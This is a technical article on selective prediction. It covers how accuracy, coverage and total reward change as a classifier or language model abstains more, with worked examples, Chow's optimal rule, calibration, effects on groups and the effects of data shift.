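# Selective prediction: how accuracy and reward change with the abstention rate

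## What does a system do when it abstains, and how is the trade-off drawn?

Selective prediction is the study of machine learning systems that may decline to answer. For example, a program that reads medical scans might label the ones it can classify reliably and pass the rest to a doctor. A system abstains when it gives no answer on a case and either passes it to a person or another system, or refuses. Older papers use the terms "rejecting" a case and "reject option" for the same idea.

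A system that abstains mostly on cases it would have got wrong is more accurate on the rest than it would be if it answered everything, but it answers fewer cases. C. K. Chow derived the optimal rule for this trade-off in papers from 1957 and 1970, assuming all the relevant probabilities are known. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave it its current name, the risk-coverage trade-off. It now comes up often with large language models, because abstention is a fairly direct way to reduce fluent but false output.

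### The parts of a system that can abstain

Start with a base system that answers every case. Add a confidence score, a number attached to each case that should come out higher where the answer is more likely to be right. Then pick a threshold. The system answers when the score reaches the threshold and abstains when it doesn't:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

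Here $f$ is the base system, $s$ the confidence score and $\tau$ the threshold.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the older sources of scores: a classifier's estimated class probabilities, a case's distance from the classifier's decision boundary, and the disagreement among several models. For language models, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the probability the model assigns to its own answer text, the agreement among several sampled answers, the model's reply when prompted to evaluate itself, and the output of a small classifier (a "probe") trained on the model's internal activations.

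Selective predictors commonly decide whether to abstain by comparing a score with a threshold, but El-Yaniv and Wiener define a selective classifier more generally as a classifier paired with a selection function, which may be randomized. They also show that thresholding is not always best. In a noise-free setting where the goal is zero errors, the optimal selector abstains whenever any two hypotheses that fit the training data disagree about the case, and thresholding a score does not produce that rule. Thresholding is convenient, though, because moving the threshold changes how often the system abstains without retraining.

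### Which refusals count

Abstaining here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, when the question has an answer but the system would probably get it wrong. Chatbots also decline to answer for other reasons, which the same mathematics doesn't cover.

A reply that points out a question's false premise counts as an answer rather than an abstention, because it can be right or wrong. For example, the best reply to a question about what Napoleon thought of the telephone is that it did not exist in his lifetime. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applies this distinction in a system that checks scientific claims. The system can return three verdicts, "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information", and it abstains if the confidence score behind its verdict is too low. The score is the gap between the strongest supporting and the strongest contradicting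 evidence, taken on whichever essential condition of the claim shows the widest gap. One drawback is that a claim the evidence neither supports nor contradicts gets a low score, so raising the threshold will tend to withdraw "not enough information" verdicts early, including correct ones.

Refusing a harmful request is a different kind of abstention, because the system may well have the correct answer but withhold it under a usage policy. The decision does not depend on how likely the system is to be right, so including such requests in a test set raises the abstention rate without any change in the confidence threshold. Even when a system abstains for lack of knowledge, how much abstention is desirable depends on who is asking and why, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), which cites a survey of the field by Wen and colleagues.

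Hendrickx and colleagues identify two sources of lack of knowledge. A case can be ambiguous, because the available features don't settle the answer or the model is too simple to capture the pattern. Or it can be novel, unlike anything in the training data. The difference matters when choosing a score, because a classifier that has only learned to tell classes apart has no information about which inputs are common, so its confidence can be high on a novel case it should not answer.

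### From a target rate to a threshold

Suppose a system faces ten questions, and its chances of answering them correctly are

0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95.

Suppose also, for now, that its confidence score equals these chances exactly. The people running it have enough staff to handle four questions in ten by hand, so they want the abstention rate $\alpha$, the share of all cases on which the system abstains, to be 0.4. Any threshold above 0.35 and no higher than 0.45 gives this rate, since exactly four scores then fall below the threshold.

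In general, the threshold is the $\alpha$-quantile of the system's scores on held-out cases, meaning the value that a share $\alpha$ of those scores lies below. Held-out cases are cases kept back from training. They matter because a system usually looks more confident on data it has learned from than on new data.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, measured how closely the achieved abstention rate matched the target for two language models on two sets of mathematics problems. Their system can stop partway through an answer, so the score for each problem is the lowest confidence estimate reached along the way. For each trained version of their estimator, they split the test problems in half at random 20 times, set the threshold on one half and measured the abstention rate on the other. The achieved rate missed the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average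 in every setting. This is a close match, but both halves came from the same collection of problems. If incoming questions are harder than those used to set the threshold, more scores will fall below it and the abstention rate will rise.

With ten held-out cases, the abstention rate can only change in steps of 0.1, and the system either answers all cases with the same score or abstains on all of them.

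### Coverage, selective accuracy and the curve

Say the system gets $C$ answers right and $E$ wrong out of $N$ cases, and abstains on the rest. Everything else follows from these counts, which are the ones that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N} = 1-\alpha, \qquad S(\alpha) = \frac{C}{C+E}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E} = 1 - S(\alpha)$$

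Coverage is the share of cases answered. Selective accuracy, $S(\alpha)$, is accuracy on the answered cases. Selective risk is the average loss on those same cases, which equals the error rate when answers are scored as right or wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener define it for any bounded loss, so a small error can count for less than a large one. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applies their definitions to neural networks.

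In the ten-question example, dropping the least likely questions first gives the following.

| Abstention rate $\alpha$ | Questions answered | Expected right answers | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.15 | 0.515 | 0.485 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 4.95 | 0.619 | 0.381 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4.35 | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.90 | 0.780 | 0.220 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.65 | 0.883 | 0.117 |
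| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.050 |

The third and fourth columns change in opposite directions because each abstention raises the accuracy of the remaining answers and lowers the expected number of correct answers. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on the total reward, which also includes some credit for each abstention.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies over its whole range. Early work on question answering by language models, such as *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), already used it as the standard plot. El-Yaniv and Wiener put risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical, but most later plots put coverage on the horizontal axis.

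Another type of plot shows accuracy against the abstention rate. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010) proposed it in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, for classifiers that diagnose disease from gene activity. It is the risk-coverage plot rotated by 180 degrees, so it holds the same information. For example, a point at coverage 0.6 and risk 0.275 becomes a point at abstention rate 0.4 and accuracy 0.725. Readers can use the plot to find which classifier reaches a required accuracy with the least abstention, or which is most accurate at an abstention rate they can accept.

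Nadeem and colleagues draw every curve as ending at 100% accuracy when the system abstains on everything. This is only a convention, because selective accuracy is zero divided by zero when there are no answers. In the ten-question example, the last defined point is 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.9$.

One reason to draw the whole curve is that the better system at one abstention rate can be the worse one at another. In one simulation with synthetic data, a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) was about 87% accurate with no abstention, compared with 85% for a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. At a 50% abstention rate, the random forest was more accurate.

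Zhang and colleagues give a starker example for language models. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Over all questions, the first gives 4.95% right answers and 0.05% wrong ones, and the second gives 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%. A fair comparison holds coverage fixed, which requires a system whose coverage can be adjusted. Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it, which has its own problems.

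### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two quite separate ways, and it is easy to run them together.

A score ranks answers well if the likely errors come last. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as a half. A value of 0.5 means the score ranks answers no better than chance. A score is well calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right. For example, eight in ten answers with a score of 0.8 should be right.

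The curve depends only on how the model ranks cases by confidence. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that flag harmful content, measures how much this ranking contributes by having six models answer half the cases, chosen either at random or by confidence. Random abstention leaves selective risk unchanged apart from chance variation, so it serves as the baseline. Confidence-based abstention lowered the risk of all six models, from 0.136 to 0.044 for the best and from 0.464 to 0.332 for the worst.

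Using one threshold for every case assumes that the score can rank different kinds of cases against each other. A score might order the easy questions well and the hard questions well, yet rank the two groups wrongly against each other. This mattered little in *Safety-Flag*. Ranking cases separately within each data set, instead of all together, changed the risk at half coverage by at most 0.013 for the four models compared, and did not always reduce it. The mismatch can be larger elsewhere, and Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems that use separate thresholds for separate regions or classes.

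Calibration doesn't affect the curve as long as the order of the scores stays the same. Suppose we square every score in the ten-question example. The 0.70 becomes 0.49, the 0.55 becomes about 0.30, and nearly all the stated probabilities are now badly wrong. But the order is unchanged, so at an abstention rate of 0.4 the system still drops the same four questions, and selective accuracy is still 0.725. Davidov and colleagues tested three order-preserving distortions, including squaring, on real data, and the curves coincided exactly. Adding random noise to the scores, which changes their order, lowered accuracy. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy fell by about 1–2% when the noise was as large as the natural spread of the scores, and by 7–9% when it was twice as large.

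A perfectly calibrated score can also be useless for abstaining. If all ten questions get the same score, 0.515, and 51.5% of the answers are right on average, the score is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold keeps all ten questions or none. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selection. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It depends on both calibration and selection quality, so a better Brier score doesn't show that calibration has improved, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out.

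Calibration matters again once the threshold is no longer a quantile of the scores. Often people have no target abstention rate but do have some idea of what an abstention is worth. The abstention payoff $r$ is the reward for one abstention when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The expected reward for answering is the probability that the answer is right, so the system should answer when that probability is at least $r$. The threshold on the scores is then $r$ itself, so the scores have to be calibrated probabilities.

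With $r = 0.5$, the system in the example abstains on five questions when it uses the true probabilities and on seven when it uses the squared scores. The two extra questions have success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.70, so answering them has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Abstaining on them still raises selective accuracy from 0.780 to 0.883, so anyone looking only at selective accuracy would take the mistake for an improvement.

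Davidov and colleagues found some miscalibration in every setting they examined. To work out which payoff each of their thresholds corresponded to, they used isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing step function from scores to observed rates of correct answers. They acknowledge that their approach could be improved when the payoff sets the threshold directly. Hendrickx and colleagues are more wary of using estimated probabilities in Chow's optimal rule, which assumes exact ones. For estimated scores, they prefer Tortorella's (2000) method, which chooses the threshold from the costs and the classifier's measured true and false positive rates.

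## Why does accuracy rise as a system abstains more, and when does it not?

C. K. Chow wrote about machines that read printed characters. Such a machine computes a posterior probability for each character, meaning the probability of that character given the image. If the highest probability is at least some threshold $t$, the machine outputs that character. Otherwise it rejects the image and leaves it to a person. Chow introduced this rule in a 1957 paper and worked out its consequences in a 1970 paper, both reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

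No rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors than this one, as Chow proved in 1957. Ties aside, any other rule with that rejection rate must answer some images whose top probability is below $t$ and reject an equal share whose top probability is above it. Rejecting the first group and answering the second instead keeps the rejection rate the same and lowers the expected number of errors. The proof makes the strong assumption that the posterior probabilities are exact.

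### What one more abstention buys

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, wrote down two integrals from which the price of abstaining follows almost at once. Let $w$ be a case's top posterior probability, and let $f(w)$ be the density of $w$ over all cases. With two classes $w$ is never below ½, so

$$\alpha(t) = \int_{1/2}^{t} f(w)\,dw, \qquad E(t) = \int_{t}^{1} (1-w)\,f(w)\,dw$$

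Here $\alpha(t)$ is the abstention rate and $E(t)$ is the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly. (Selective risk is a different number, because it leaves the abstentions out of the denominator.) Now raise the threshold slightly, from $t$ to $t + dt$. The abstention rate grows by $f(t)\,dt$. Each newly dropped case had a probability $1-t$ of being wrong, so $E$ falls by $(1-t)f(t)\,dt$. Dividing one change by the other gives

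$$\frac{dE}{d\alpha} = -(1-t)$$

At $t = 0.6$, for example, abstaining on another 100 cases removes about 40 wrong answers and 60 right ones. Chow's 1970 paper gives the same slope without assuming a smooth density, but Chow's $t$ corresponds to $1-t$ here.

As the threshold $t$ rises, $1-t$ falls, so the plot of errors against abstentions is a convex curve that starts steep and flattens out. With $n$ classes, the top probability is at least $1/n$, so the slope never exceeds $1 - 1/n$ in size. So in a two-class problem, even the best possible rule discards at least one right answer for every wrong one.

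At the other end, the slope reaches zero only when $t = 1$. In *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, Combes and Ferrie (2015) apply Chow's rule to telling quantum states apart. They point out that a threshold of 1 makes sense only if abstaining carries no penalty, in which case abstaining on everything is just as good.

The ten questions from before, dropped least likely first, show the pattern in steps of 0.1.

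| Chance of success of the question just dropped | Abstention rate | Share of all questions answered wrongly | Fall in that share | Selective accuracy | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none dropped | 0 | 0.485 | | 0.515 | |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.390 | 0.095 | 0.567 | 0.052 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.305 | 0.085 | 0.619 | 0.052 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.230 | 0.075 | 0.671 | 0.053 |
| 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.165 | 0.065 | 0.725 | 0.054 |
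| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.055 | 0.780 | 0.055 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.838 | 0.058 |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.883 | 0.046 |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.925 | 0.042 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.950 | 0.025 |

As the slope formula predicts, each entry in the fourth column is one tenth of $1 - v$, where $v$ is the dropped question's chance of success.

Chow also saw that exact probabilities give the expected error rate without anyone marking the answers. At an abstention rate of 0.4, the six remaining questions have failure probabilities of 0.45, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. These add up to 1.65 expected errors, or 0.165 of all ten questions, which matches the table. The 1970 paper proposed estimating error rates in this way from the rejection counts alone, because finding the errors in a large test set by hand was slow and expensive.

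### The slope of selective accuracy

Selective accuracy divides by the number of cases answered, and this changes its behaviour. The share of all cases that the system answers correctly is $(1-\alpha)S(\alpha)$. If $v$ is the success probability of the case the system would drop next, then dropping cases like it reduces this share at the rate $v$:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\big[(1-\alpha)S(\alpha)\big] = -v$$

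The left side expands to $(1-\alpha)S'(\alpha) - S(\alpha)$, so

$$S'(\alpha) = \frac{S(\alpha) - v}{1-\alpha}$$

Accuracy rises when the next question the system abstains on has a lower accuracy than the average of those it still answers, and falls when it has a higher one. Dropping one question changes accuracy by $S - v$ divided by the number of questions left, where $S$ is the average accuracy before the drop and $v$ is the accuracy on the dropped question. At an abstention rate of 0.4, dropping the 0.45 question raises accuracy by $(0.725 - 0.45)/5 = 0.055$, as in the table.

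Accuracy normally rises as a system abstains more because the system drops its lowest-scoring cases first. If the score ranks cases correctly, each dropped case is the worst one left, so it can't be better than average and dropping it can't lower accuracy.

This condition is weak, though. Even the question with a 0.70 chance of success meets it, because the remaining questions have higher chances. Over the first six drops in the table, the errors avoided per drop fall by about half, from 0.095 to 0.045, but the accuracy gained per drop grows slightly because fewer answers remain to average over. The accuracy column alone therefore gives no reason to stop at any point, whereas total reward peaks where $v$ reaches the abstention payoff.

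One system can also look more accurate than another because it abstains on more of the difficult cases. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) compares several ways of scoring responses in automated job interviews, measuring disagreement rather than error. The method with the lowest disagreement, 1.95%, gave a usable score to only 71.30% of responses. Another method had 4.50% disagreement but scored 92.59% of responses. As shares of all responses, the disagreements come to about 1.4% and 4.2%. The first method therefore abstained on about 21 percentage points more of the responses to avoid less than 3 points of disagreement. The paper cautions that the lower figure may come from removing difficult cases rather than from better judgement.

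### Three targets that lead to the same rule

People who run such a system usually start from something other than a threshold on a posterior probability, such as the loss from an abstention, the highest error rate they can accept, or the share of cases the system has to handle. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that fixing any of these three leads to the same kind of optimal rule. The system answers when a case's conditional risk, the expected loss from answering, is below a cut-off, and abstains when it is above. At exactly the cut-off, it answers with some fixed probability. The starting point affects only the cut-off and that probability.

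The ten questions can illustrate all three. Suppose the highest acceptable selective risk is 0.25. Answering the best five questions gives a risk of 0.220, and answering the best six gives 0.275. The optimal rule answers the best five and flips a fair coin to decide whether to answer the sixth, which has a 0.45 chance of success. That gives 1.375 expected errors over 5.5 expected answers, or exactly 0.25. Requiring a coverage of 0.55 instead leads to the same coin flip. Counting an abstention as 0.55 of an error gives the same cut-off, because answering the sixth question also carries an expected 0.55 of an error. In that case the coin flip makes no difference to the expected loss.

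Franc and colleagues show that the same form of rule is optimal for any fixed classifier, even a poor one, provided the risks are the true risks of that classifier's answers. A score that only ranks the cases correctly by risk is enough to build the rule once the cut-off is known. Choosing the cut-off from a finite sample so that the target holds on new cases is a separate statistical problem.

### How close real systems come

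Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare systems against a perfect ranker, which places every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If a classifier gets a share $a$ of all cases right, a perfect ranker would give it a selective accuracy of 1 at any coverage up to $a$, and $a/c$ at a higher coverage $c$. In the ten-question example $a$ is 0.515, so the upper bound at a coverage of 0.6 is 0.858, while Chow's rule gets 0.725. Chow's rule ranks the questions as well as the probabilities allow, so the whole gap exists because nobody can know in advance which uncertain questions will be answered correctly.

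El-Yaniv and Wiener's noise-free setting removes this kind of uncertainty and assumes that the true rule is among those the learner is choosing from. In this setting, a system with enough training data can approach the ideal curve.

Outside that setting a gap remains, and Rabanser and Papernot bound it by the sum of five terms: noise in the labels, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, sampling error, and a remainder for imperfect training and shifted data. Recalibration rarely changes the order of the scores, so it does little to reduce the ranking term. Scores that use richer features of the input or combine several models reduce it more.

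The error-reject curve was already a standard tool in character recognition by the early 1990s. In 1992 more than 40 systems took part in the First Census Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems Conference, which included a test on 58,646 handwritten digits. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed the results for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They derived the slope of the error rate among accepted digits against the rejection rate, which is the formula above with the sign reversed, and fitted a simple exponential curve to each system's error rate for rejection rates up to 15%.

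The fitted curve for IBM's entry has an error rate of 3.5% with no rejections, about 1.5% when the system rejects 5% of the digits, and about 0.7% when it rejects 10%. Over that range, the chance that the next rejected digit was misclassified falls from about 64% to 9%. Most of the other curves had the same shape, although the systems worked in different ways. For all but three of the fitted systems, the error rate at first fell 53–74% as fast as it would have if the system had rejected only wrong answers.

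One entry looked far more efficient at rejection than the rest because 90% of the digits it rejected had deliberately been given an illegal character as their answer. Each of these digits would have counted as an error if accepted, so rejecting it always removed an error. The illegal characters also raised the entry's error rate at zero rejection. A steep curve can therefore mean that a system has been made worse on its doubtful cases.

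Geist also classified 10,000 of the digits by eye, marking 1.22% as ambiguous and misclassifying 0.35% of the rest. That error rate was less than a quarter of the best machine's at the same rejection rate.

### When the ranking is poor

Random abstention, as in the *Safety-Flag* baseline, leaves the accuracy curve flat, because $v$ then equals $S$ on average. If a system's ranking is worse than random, the curve falls. For example, dropping the ten questions in order from highest to lowest success chance lowers accuracy from 0.515 to 0.467 after one question, 0.413 after two, and 0.05 when only one question is left.

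In the 1992 digit test, the machine that was most accurate with no rejections had a nearly flat error curve. Its error rate was about 1.6% on all digits and, on the fitted curve, still about 1.5% after it rejected 10% of them. IBM's entry made more than twice as many errors at zero rejection but about half as many at 10%.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule, which applies one threshold to all classes, no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated posterior probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images from several sensors. For example, suppose a classifier reports a probability of 0.8 for some images it labels forest and some it labels farmland, but is right on 90% of the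 forest images and 60% of the farmland ones. A single threshold must keep both sets or drop both, while separate thresholds can keep the forest images and drop the farmland ones.

Estimation errors also undermine Chow's method of counting errors without marking the answers. In *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions* (1972), Fukunaga and Kessell estimated the distributions of two normally distributed classes from training samples and applied Chow's rule to the estimates. As a rule of thumb, they needed at least ten training samples per input dimension to get reasonably close to the optimal curve. In their simulations with estimated distributions, the error rate calculated from the rejection counts was drastically lower than the real one. Counting errors this way is therefore least safe for systems overconfident enough to need checking.

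### Groups that lose accuracy while the average gains

Accuracy can rise overall while falling for some groups of cases. Suppose a two-class system answers 100 cases: 90 from group A, of which it gets 81 right, and 10 from group B, of which it gets 4 right. It then abstains on the 20 cases it is least sure of, 16 from A and 4 from B. It had been right on 8 of the 16 and 2 of the 4. Accuracy on the remaining cases rises from 85% to 94% overall and from 90% to 99% on group A. On group B it falls from 40% to 33%, because the system was right on half of the B cases it dropped, and most of those it still answers are confident mistakes.

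Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this in five real data sets in which models are known to rely on misleading cues. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in a chest X-ray. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. The researchers split each data set into groups by the correct label and the misleading cue, trained standard models, and ranked cases by the model's confidence in its chosen label.

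Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five data sets. The worst group, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage, did much less well:

- On CelebA, where the task is to tell hair colour from photographs of faces, accuracy on the worst group fell as abstention increased.
- On three data sets (the chest X-rays, photographs of birds, and online comments) it went up in places and down in others.
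- On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage went from full to 50%. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two widened from 12 points to 20.

The slope formula explains the CelebA result. In a two-class problem, the system first drops cases where it has almost no preference between the classes, and about half of its answers on them are right. So $v$ starts at about 0.5 in every group. If the group's accuracy is above 50%, the first abstentions raise it. If it is below 50%, as for the worst group on CelebA, they lower it. Jones and colleagues prove that accuracy then keeps moving in the same direction along the whole curve if the margins (the model's confidence, counted as negative when the answer is wrong) have a symmetric distribution that meets a further shape condition. Many common bell-shaped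 distributions qualify. The theorem does not cover the bird photographs or the X-rays because their margins were lopsided, although accuracy on the worst group was above 50% at full coverage.

They also tested whether abstention treats the groups evenly. For each threshold, they built a reference that makes the same number of right and wrong predictions as the real system but spreads them over the cases without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst group than this reference. When they trained models to minimise loss on the worst group instead of average loss, abstention improved accuracy for the worst groups too, at a rate close to that of the reference. This method needs group labels during training, which are often not available.

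Abstention can harm a group in ways other than lower accuracy. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that handing uncertain cases to people is not neutral, because a model's uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups. Members of those groups then get the machine's answer less often, and whether that harms them depends on the fallback.

A group's error rate may also be low only because the system answered very few of its cases. For this reason, *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), which studies models that classify images using both pictures and text, measures each group's coverage as well as its error rate. It sets one threshold for a chosen overall coverage, such as 80%, and reports how far the coverage of the least-answered group falls below that level. It gives a group's error rate only if the system answered at least 25 of that group's images. This minimum is sensible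 because the groups of interest are often small, and heavy abstention leaves even fewer answered images in each.

### Unfamiliar data

Confidently wrong answers also appear when the incoming cases stop resembling the training data. Suppose two unfamiliar questions are added to the ten. The system gives each a score of 0.97, the highest of all, but has only a 0.3 chance of answering each correctly. With no abstention, accuracy on the twelve questions is 0.479. As the system drops its lowest-scoring questions, accuracy rises to 0.658 with six left, then falls to 0.613 with four left and 0.3 with two. Accuracy starts to fall when the system drops questions it is more likely to get right than the average remaining question. The unfamiliar questions have the highest scores and are dropped last, so they make up a growing share of the answers.

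Such cases therefore do the most harm at the most cautious setting, and a test set drawn from the same source as the training data would not reveal this harm. Rabanser and Papernot found in experiments that the accuracy curve fell further below the perfect-ranking bound as the shift in the data grew. They conclude that fixing this requires training designed to withstand shift.

Another option, described by Hendrickx and colleagues, is to filter out cases that differ too much from the training data before they reach the predictor, whether the cause is a broken sensor, a gradual change in the population, or an input built to fool the model. Such a filter works with any predictor and can be added to one already in use. But it doesn't use information about where the predictor makes mistakes, so it accepts ambiguous cases that resemble the training data, and the system still needs a confidence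 score to catch those.

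## How does total reward change as the abstention rate rises?

Selective accuracy ignores the cases on which a system abstains. Total reward counts them as well, crediting each abstention with the payoff $r$:

$$J(\alpha) = \alpha\, r + (1-\alpha)\,S(\alpha)$$

A share $\alpha$ of the cases earns $r$ each for abstention and the rest earn $S(\alpha)$ on average, so the average reward over all cases is $\alpha r + (1-\alpha)S(\alpha)$. Davidov and colleagues gave this identity in April 2026 for language models that can abstain, but the practice of assigning a value to abstention is much older. Chow's 1957 paper assigned a large loss to errors, a smaller one to rejections (abstentions) and the smallest to correct readings, then derived the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow's 1970 paper set the loss to 0 for a correct reading and 1 for an error, which leaves the loss for a rejection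 as the only free number. Reward is one minus this loss, so a reward of 0.4 for abstaining is equivalent to counting an abstention as 0.6 of an error.

In this section, $r$ stays fixed while $\alpha$ varies. Choosing $r$ is a separate problem. Some published curves let the payoff change with the abstention rate, so they have a different shape and meaning.

### The curve at a fixed payoff

The slope follows from the definitions. As before, $v$ is the success probability of the case the system would drop next. The share of right answers falls at the rate $v$ while the credit for abstentions grows at the rate $r$, so

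$$\frac{dJ}{d\alpha} = r - v$$

Each additional abstention replaces an answer with an average reward of $v$ with a reward of $r$. If the score ranks cases correctly, $v$ never falls as the system abstains more, so total reward is a concave function of the abstention rate. It rises while $v$ is below $r$, peaks where $v = r$, and falls once $v$ exceeds $r$.

Here are the ten questions again, with $r = 0.4$.

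| Abstention rate | Chance of success of the question just dropped | Change in reward | Selective accuracy | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none dropped | | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | +0.035 | 0.567 | 0.550 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | +0.025 | 0.619 | 0.575 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | +0.015 | 0.671 | 0.590 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | +0.005 | 0.725 | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.005 | 0.780 | 0.590 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | −0.015 | 0.838 | 0.575 |
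| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.030 | 0.883 | 0.545 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.040 | 0.925 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.050 | 0.950 | 0.455 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | −0.055 | undefined | 0.400 |

Accuracy and reward both rise until the abstention rate reaches 0.4. Beyond that, accuracy keeps rising but reward falls. At an abstention rate of 0.9, the system is 95% accurate on what it answers, but its reward is 0.455, which is less than the 0.515 it would get by answering everything.

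The fitted curve for IBM's entry in the 1992 digit test shows where such a peak might fall on real data. Rejecting any digits raised total reward only if an abstention was worth more than about 0.36, the chance that the first rejected digit was right. Raising the rejection rate beyond 10% increased total reward further only if an abstention was worth more than about 0.91.

Davidov and colleagues also write the identity as $J = S - \alpha(S - r)$, which is accuracy minus a penalty of $S - r$ for each abstention. The penalty is positive at every rate in the table, since $S$ is always above 0.4, but abstaining can still raise $J$ because each useful abstention also raises $S$. The penalty grows with $S$, from 0.167 at a rate of 0.1 to 0.55 at a rate of 0.9. Whether the next abstention raises $J$ depends on how $r$ compares with $v$, not on $S$.

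Unlike accuracy, total reward is an average over all cases, so the right decision on one case doesn't depend on the others. This also holds for graded losses if $v$ is redefined as the expected reward from answering. Chow's 1957 paper allowed for graded losses, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine.

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the same scoring to systems that predict a number. The loss is the squared error for an answer and a fixed amount for an abstention, so the best rule is to answer when the predicted variance is no greater than that amount. If the loss for abstaining is 4, the system should answer when its prediction has a standard deviation of 1, because the expected loss is 1. With a standard deviation of 3, the expected loss is 9, and abstaining reduces it by 5. The paper points out that mean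 squared error, the usual measure of such systems, depends only on the predictions. A system could therefore estimate its own variance much better, and get a higher total reward by choosing better when to abstain, with the same mean squared error.

### The gain as a sum of shortfalls

Adding up the slope from 0 to $\alpha$ gives the gain over never abstaining. For $N$ cases with success probabilities $v_i$,

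$$J(\alpha) - J(0) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{abstained}} (r - v_i)$$

Abstaining on a case adds its shortfall to the total reward. The shortfall is the amount by which the case's chance of success is below the payoff for abstaining. At the peak of the table, the four shortfalls are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. They add up to 0.80, or 0.08 per question, which equals 0.595 − 0.515. The formula holds for any way of choosing which cases to drop, but abstaining on a case with $v_i$ above $r$ lowers the total.

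These are expected values, and single outcomes vary much more. Abstaining on the question with a 0.35 chance of a correct answer gains 0.4 if the answer would have been wrong and loses 0.6 if it would have been right, for an average gain of 0.65 × 0.4 − 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.05. Davidov and colleagues prove a version of the formula for systems that stop partway through an answer, using the chance of success at the moment of stopping. The main step of their proof likewise replaces the unknown outcome with its probability.

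The best a system can do when it decides once per case is to abstain wherever the shortfall is positive. If $V$ is the success probability of a randomly drawn case, the best attainable gain is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r - V,\, 0)\big]$$

Two upper limits follow from the definitions:

- No shortfall can exceed $r$, because a probability can't be negative. So the gain from one-shot abstention is never more than $\alpha r$. In the example this limit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, twice the actual gain. A system reaches it only if every case it drops was hopeless.
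- Abstaining helps only where the answer would have been wrong, so the gain is also at most $r$ times the error rate without abstention. This gives 0.4 × 0.485 = 0.194, which a system could reach only by knowing in advance which answers would fail.

### Checking a change of threshold by counting

Nobody knows the $v_i$ of real cases, but marked answers are enough to compare two settings. Moving to a higher abstention rate pays if the share of right answers among the extra abstentions is below $r$. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) proves an equivalent condition, with a cost of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and $\rho$ for a rejection. It compares two operating points through a number $\beta$, called relative optimality, and the point with more rejections has the lower cost when

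$$\frac{\beta + 1}{2} > \rho$$

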